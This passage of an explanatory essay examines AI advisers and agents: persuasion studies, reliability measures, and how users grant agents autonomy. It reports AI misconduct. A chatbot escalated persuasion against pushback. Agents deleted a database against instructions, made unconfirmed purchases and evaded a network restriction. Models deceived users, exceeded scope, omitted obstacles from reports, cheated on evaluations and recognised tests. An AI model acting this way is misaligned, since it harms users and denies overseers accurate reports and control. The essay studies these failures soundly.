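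In the first study, the change was still present ten days later among the people who returned. Participants had typically moved from belief to neutrality rather than disagreement. The researchers measured only what people said they believed, not whether they invested differently.

The questions behind these misconceptions have known answers, and the researchers gave the chatbot finance professors' reasoning. Nobody can provide the equivalent for the woman with the job offer. A chatbot instructed to argue her out of going would do so whether or not going was a mistake. It might succeed, since people in other experiments gave up correct beliefs when a chatbot argued against them.

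### Users who push back

The woman could protect herself by questioning the chatbot's advice. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried this. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and many asked it to clarify or justify its suggestions. Its replies escalated in three stages:

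1. It produced more statistics and information in support of its first conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort, but kept the conclusion.
3. After further questions, it combined claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport.

Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, or about 60 prompts each. An abstract of Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. The larger number may include people who never questioned the chatbot.

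The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. He adds that a student might also defend their approach to a professor. These objections are reasonable, since newer models may respond differently and a good colleague does not drop a sound recommendation just because someone questions it. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o had the opposite fault and made the model agree too easily.

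The chatbot's response to an objection is evidence about the objection only if the chatbot concedes more often to good objections than to bad ones. Researchers could test this by planting an error in the company's accounts, then raising one objection that points to the error and another, equally forceful, that doesn't. The test would work even if nobody knew which brand was the best investment.

### Measuring help with a decision

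Earlier research on people working with AI mostly used tasks that have a score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

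| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, the result varied by task. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI, much as the user in the example of two advisers gained by knowing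 which answers to accept.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old. If the pattern still holds, AI alone would beat a person and AI working together more often on scored tasks as systems improve. Shaw and Nave's later experiment with puzzles is a partial exception, because participants who were paid and given feedback gained nothing from a chatbot that was less accurate than they were.

The choice of a job abroad does not fit this design, because there is no "AI alone" condition to compare with. A system can't make the decision for the woman without learning what she wants, and she may work that out only by talking about it. A useful study would compare people who decide with and without a thought partner, and it would need to measure some outcome other than a score.

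Researchers could evaluate AI as a partner in thinking by the quality of the decisions people make with its help. How a new job turns out is a poor measure of one person's decision to take it, since a sensible choice can end badly if the employer goes bankrupt. Researchers could ask people to write down their aims before deciding. Judges who don't know which people had help could then rate whether each decision took account of those aims, the main alternatives and the facts available at the time.

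Another measure is how well people reason afterwards. Mack claims that students whose coach prompted them to reason were better able to explain their thinking and apply it to new scenarios. Researchers should test people without the AI, because otherwise judges may rate the chatbot's prose. In the job example, researchers could ask the woman for the best argument against her choice and what facts would change her mind.

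Researchers could also ask her a year later whether she regrets the decision. But she won't know how the other choice would have gone, and praise from a chatbot might reduce her regret without improving the decision. Detecting a difference in regret would also take a large study. If 30% of people regretted such a decision without a thought partner and 25% with one, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level.

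Each measure has a different weakness, so a result would be more convincing if it appeared on all three. If a chatbot lowered people's regret but they couldn't give an argument against their choice, it probably made them feel better without helping them think.

### Judgement or style

A sceptic can say that when a question has no answer key, people who praise an adviser's judgement are really praising its manner. Some of the evidence on challenge supports this. Mack's students thought Frankie was more intelligent when it adapted to what they had said earlier, even when its guidance had limited substance. The participants who called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair" also had no way to check whether it was.

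The third study by Ross and colleagues is harder to interpret. They matched the complexity of the correcting chatbot's arguments to the participant's financial knowledge, or set it well above or below that level. Matched arguments lowered belief by 54 points, and arguments that were too simple lowered it by about 29 points less. Participants who got the simple arguments also rated the chatbot as less competent. But arguments above a participant's level worked about as well as matched ones. If the chatbot succeeded because its arguments suited the user, arguments that were too complex should also have been less effective. Participants may have taken complexity as a sign of expertise, or they may have understood the harder arguments. The result is uncertain in any case, because the analysis kept only 44% of the matched group, compared with 71% and 80% of the other two groups.

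Users' ratings can't establish that an adviser has good judgement, but experiments can still separate judgement from style. Researchers could give two groups the same objection in different styles, and give a third group an irrelevant objection in the better style. If people reason better only after the relevant objection, its content must have made the difference. The second study by Ross and colleagues came close to such a test. One chatbot tried to correct people's beliefs and another only discussed them. Both wrote fluently, but only the correcting chatbot changed beliefs on average.

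Many contributions that can't be graded as right or wrong still lead to facts that someone can check. If the woman learns that her husband could not get a work permit, the chatbot's question about him was a good one, even if it was clumsily worded. She can also recall whether she said that she wanted to be near her father.

The sceptic has a stronger case when the question is how much her father's illness should count against the higher salary. No later fact will settle that, and if she prefers one chatbot's opinion to another's, she may just like how it is written. A thought partner can help her see what she would give up with either choice, but it has no special authority to tell her which loss is worse.

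## AI agents that act on a user's behalf

Suppose the woman takes the job abroad and asks an AI agent to arrange the move. If a chatbot gave her the wrong date for ending her lease, she could notice the mistake before writing to the landlord. An agent may send the letter itself and report that it has dealt with the lease. Unless she reads the letter, she can judge the agent's work only by that report.

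*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases where an agent's mistake took effect before anyone could stop it. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. At that success rate, a reviewer who checks each piece of work and catches nine mistakes in ten reduces the failures from ten tasks in a hundred to one.

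People monitoring an agent may still be slow to stop it. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, which should have had no internet access, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

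### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In October 2026, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex. The model was meant to handle complex tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story on CNA, relays the Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. The Journal also reported that the model had trouble staying within its authorised scope. It pushed ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

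According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was more capable of completing complex tasks in the tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. But in a statement quoted in Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for how it told users about its work.

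So OpenAI rejected a model for its conduct although it was good at finishing tasks. The statement included no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model overstepped or how much more capable it was. "Deception" is also ambiguous, because an agent might give a false account of a long task after losing track of what it did, or because training rewarded reports that sounded successful. The user would be misled in both cases, but better record-keeping would fix only the first.

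Jain told the Journal that it is still hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it get past obstacles. In the example of the move, if the landlord's website rejects the woman's form, one agent might give up, while a more persistent one looks for another way and may find her password in an old email and log in as her. Training that rewards only finished tasks would favour the persistent agent, whether or not she had allowed it to read her email.

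A company gives something up when it cancels a planned release, so the cancellation is better evidence of concern for users than the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, which followed public complaints. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems, so it also had reason to protect its reputation.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then the company had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

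IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model beat GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. It did so at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's own results.

Its conduct had not improved in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. thezvi's commentary on the document, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the passage. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether the new model reports its work better than the cancelled one did.

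An agent can leave out an obstacle without saying anything false. It could truthfully report that it compared four removal firms and booked the cheapest, but not mention that two other firms' websites failed to load. The user wouldn't know that one of those firms might have been cheaper, and checking each sentence of the report against the facts would find no errors.

The same document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. This makes good conduct in tests weaker evidence of how an agent will behave when working for a user, since an agent that can recognise a test might behave differently outside one.

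An agent's conduct can also vary from one setting to another. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

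### A score that depends on conduct

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, found that it could not separate capability from conduct when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs by getting a passing mark in a way the task did not allow, and its time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

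| How METR treated runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left them out | about 71 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR calls none of the three robust. To see how the treatment of cheating affects the result, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if those runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, so the model would be below, exactly at or above that level depending on the method.

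Each way of counting the runs in which a model cheated rests on a doubtful assumption. Treating them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but it may just have found a quicker way. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may cheat mostly on tasks that are hard to do honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do.

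The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants the work done. If a programmer asks an agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests, the program is still broken. An open failure would have been better, because the programmer would have known the program still needed work. Whether the agent takes the shortcut depends on its integrity as much as its ability, and here it also changes the agent's measured ability.

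### The same result every time

A user needs more from an agent than a high average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it completes ten in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. To complete ten in a row 90% of the time, it would have to succeed on about 99% of single runs.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. A second agent might also average 90% but always succeed on nine kinds of task and always fail on the tenth. It will always complete ten tasks in a row if they are all of the nine kinds it can do, and a user will soon learn not to give it the tenth kind. Both agents have the same average accuracy, but only with the second can the user know in advance which tasks to delegate.

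Rabanser and colleagues propose measures to distinguish between such agents. They borrowed the general approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must know how a system fails as well as how often. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| What the user needs | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| The same outcome each time | Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
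| The same steps in the same order | Sequence consistency | 1 − average difference between the action sequences of two runs |
| Success despite rewording or faults | Robustness | Accuracy under the changed conditions / normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Confidence that matches results | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Respect for the rules | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
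| Limited damage | Harm score | 1 − average severity of violations, among tasks that have one |

With enough runs, the first agent in the example scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, on outcome consistency, and the second scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

Order can matter even when an agent takes the same actions every time. Suppose a customer service agent looks up a booking, checks the customer's identity and issues a refund, but on the next run issues the refund before checking identity. The two runs are identical on a measure that only counts types of action. Sequence consistency instead takes the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, here two, divides it by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar actions from run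 to run but varied the order.

Some developers now publish a stricter figure than average accuracy. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five independent attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A user who asks once and cannot check the answer would want to know that average.

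### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers ran each task five times, repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

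Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Most agents coped well with tool failures, such as a broken connection, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

The agents also rated their own confidence after finishing each task. In recent models, these ratings matched actual success rates noticeably better (calibration). The ratings also generally got better at separating successful tasks from failed ones (discrimination) on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

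The agents may have become much more useful even though their reliability improved only slightly. An agent that fails every time has perfect outcome consistency. If a newer model raises the success rate on every task from 10% to 50%, consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although most users would prefer the newer model. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability separately from capability, so a user has to look at both. Their sample includes only models released before GPT-6 Astra.

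Mistakes in the tests can distort the measures too. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration looked better on those 26. An agent will seem overconfident if it confidently does a task correctly but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

### Rules and damage

Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check whether agents on τ-bench had made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer talk them out of following a policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

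Running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, which makes rare violations hard to measure. If an agent breaks a serious rule in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is a 27% chance that the test will find no serious violations. A business that used the same agent to handle 10,000 requests would expect about 100.

Averages can also hide how bad the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and combine the two safety measures as follows:

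safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

An agent that makes a minor slip (severity 0.25) in 8% of tasks would have the same safety score, 0.98, as one that does something disastrous (severity 1) in 2% of tasks, but most people would much rather employ the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard limit.

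### When to ask

The measures do not directly test whether an agent asks for permission at the right moment. An agent saves the user little work if it asks about everything, but if it never asks, it will eventually do something the user would have forbidden.

A rough rule is to compare the cost of asking with the harm of guessing wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the user would object to an action, *h* the harm if the agent does it anyway, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when

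*q* × *h* > *c*

Suppose answering a question takes £1 worth of the woman's time. If the agent is about to book a removal van, and cancelling it would be £5 worth of trouble, it should ask only when there is more than a 20% chance she would object. If it is about to end her lease, and a mistake would cost her £2,000, it should ask even when that chance is one in a thousand. An agent can therefore interrupt her less often when its steps are reversible. It could draft the letter to the landlord and hold it until the evening so that she has time to stop it.

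The rule works only if the agent estimates *q* accurately, which the user can't easily check. This is one reason to set an authorised scope in advance. If the woman has told the agent not to touch her savings, it should leave them alone even if it estimates a 99.9% chance that she would approve. The agent may be right that another deposit account would be better for her, but a limit it can override whenever it is confident gives her little protection if it is overconfident.

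OpenAI tests some of this conduct. Its safety document for two other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and not deceiving users.

### Truthful reports of failure

An agent's report matters most when the work has gone wrong. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and reports the ten failures, while another completes 95 but reports that all 100 are done. The user takes 3 minutes to check a task and 10 minutes to redo a failed one.

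| What the user does | Time spent | Failures left undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Redoes the tasks that the first agent reports as failed | 100 minutes | 0 |
| Accepts all of the second agent's reports | 0 minutes | 5 |
| Checks all of the second agent's work and redoes the failures | 350 minutes | 0 |

The second agent is more accurate, but it is the better choice only if an undiscovered failure is less bad for the user than losing 20 minutes. That might be true of a missing paragraph in a summary, but an unsent notice to a landlord would be far worse.

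The first agent resembles the adviser that flagged its doubtful answers, but its job is easier. It only has to report what it has already found, such as a page that would not load, and doesn't have to judge how likely it is to be right. When GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out obstacles it has found, it already has the information, so a user can't fix the omission by asking it to think harder.

### How users give agents more permission

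In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used records from its coding agent, Claude Code, to study how people supervise agents. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it carry them all out automatically. New users chose the automatic option in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience chose it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The rise in interruptions may partly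 reflect this change in method, so it does not establish that experienced users catch as many mistakes as before.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% were using AI tools or planning to, up from 76% a year earlier, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the tools' output and 46% distrusted it. The survey covers all kinds of AI tools, not just agents, and the developers who use the tools most may not be the ones who distrust them.

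Programmers have a good reason to rely on tools they distrust, because they can run the code to see whether it works. In this respect, they are more like the laboratory participants who received feedback than those who did not. Testing doesn't offer the same protection when users must approve an agent's actions in advance, because a test run afterwards can't restore a deleted database.

### Performance or habit

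Users may give an agent more permission because it has done well, which would mean that trust follows performance, or out of habit, because approving requests has become tedious. Anthropic's records fit both explanations. The agent's longest turns, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was fairly steady and did not jump with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product as other possible causes. Because Anthropic sells the agent, it has an interest in users giving the agent more freedom.

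Selection could produce the same pattern even if no individual user changed. People whose agent ruined a project early on may have stopped using it, leaving only lucky or easy-going users at 750 sessions.

A user can estimate how many sessions without an accident would justify approving everything in advance. Suppose advance approval saves the user 5 minutes a session, and a serious accident that a review would have prevented would lose them 20 hours. The saving is worth the risk if such accidents happen in fewer than one session in 240. A user who starts with no idea of the risk can apply the formula used earlier for an adviser with an unknown record. After *n* sessions without an accident, the chance of one in the next session is 1/(*n* + 2). After 48 sessions this is 2%, so the user would expect to lose 24 minutes to save 5. The expected loss would fall to 5 minutes, equal to the saving,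 only after 238 sessions without an accident.

By this standard, many experienced users of Claude Code could be justified, but new users who approve everything in advance mostly could not, unless they have learned from other people's experience. However, the calculation includes only accidents that users notice. A deleted database is obvious, but a user may never find out that an agent read a file without permission or left an obstacle out of its report, and would then count that session as accident-free.

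An experiment could test whether users give an agent more permission because it performs well or out of habit. Researchers could randomly give some users an agent that makes more mistakes, all harmless and visible, and see whether those users are slower to approve actions in advance. If permission grew equally fast in both groups, the cause would be habit. The researchers could also have the agent propose a plainly out-of-scope action in a safe copy of the user's files and record how many users at each level of experience stop it.

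Even a long and accurate record shows only how an agent handles the kind of work it has already done. OpenAI (2026) describes its "dots", which run on GPT-6 Astra, as always-on agents "built to handle everything", but a user who has watched an agent write code for 238 sessions without an accident has learned very little about how it would manage a bank account.
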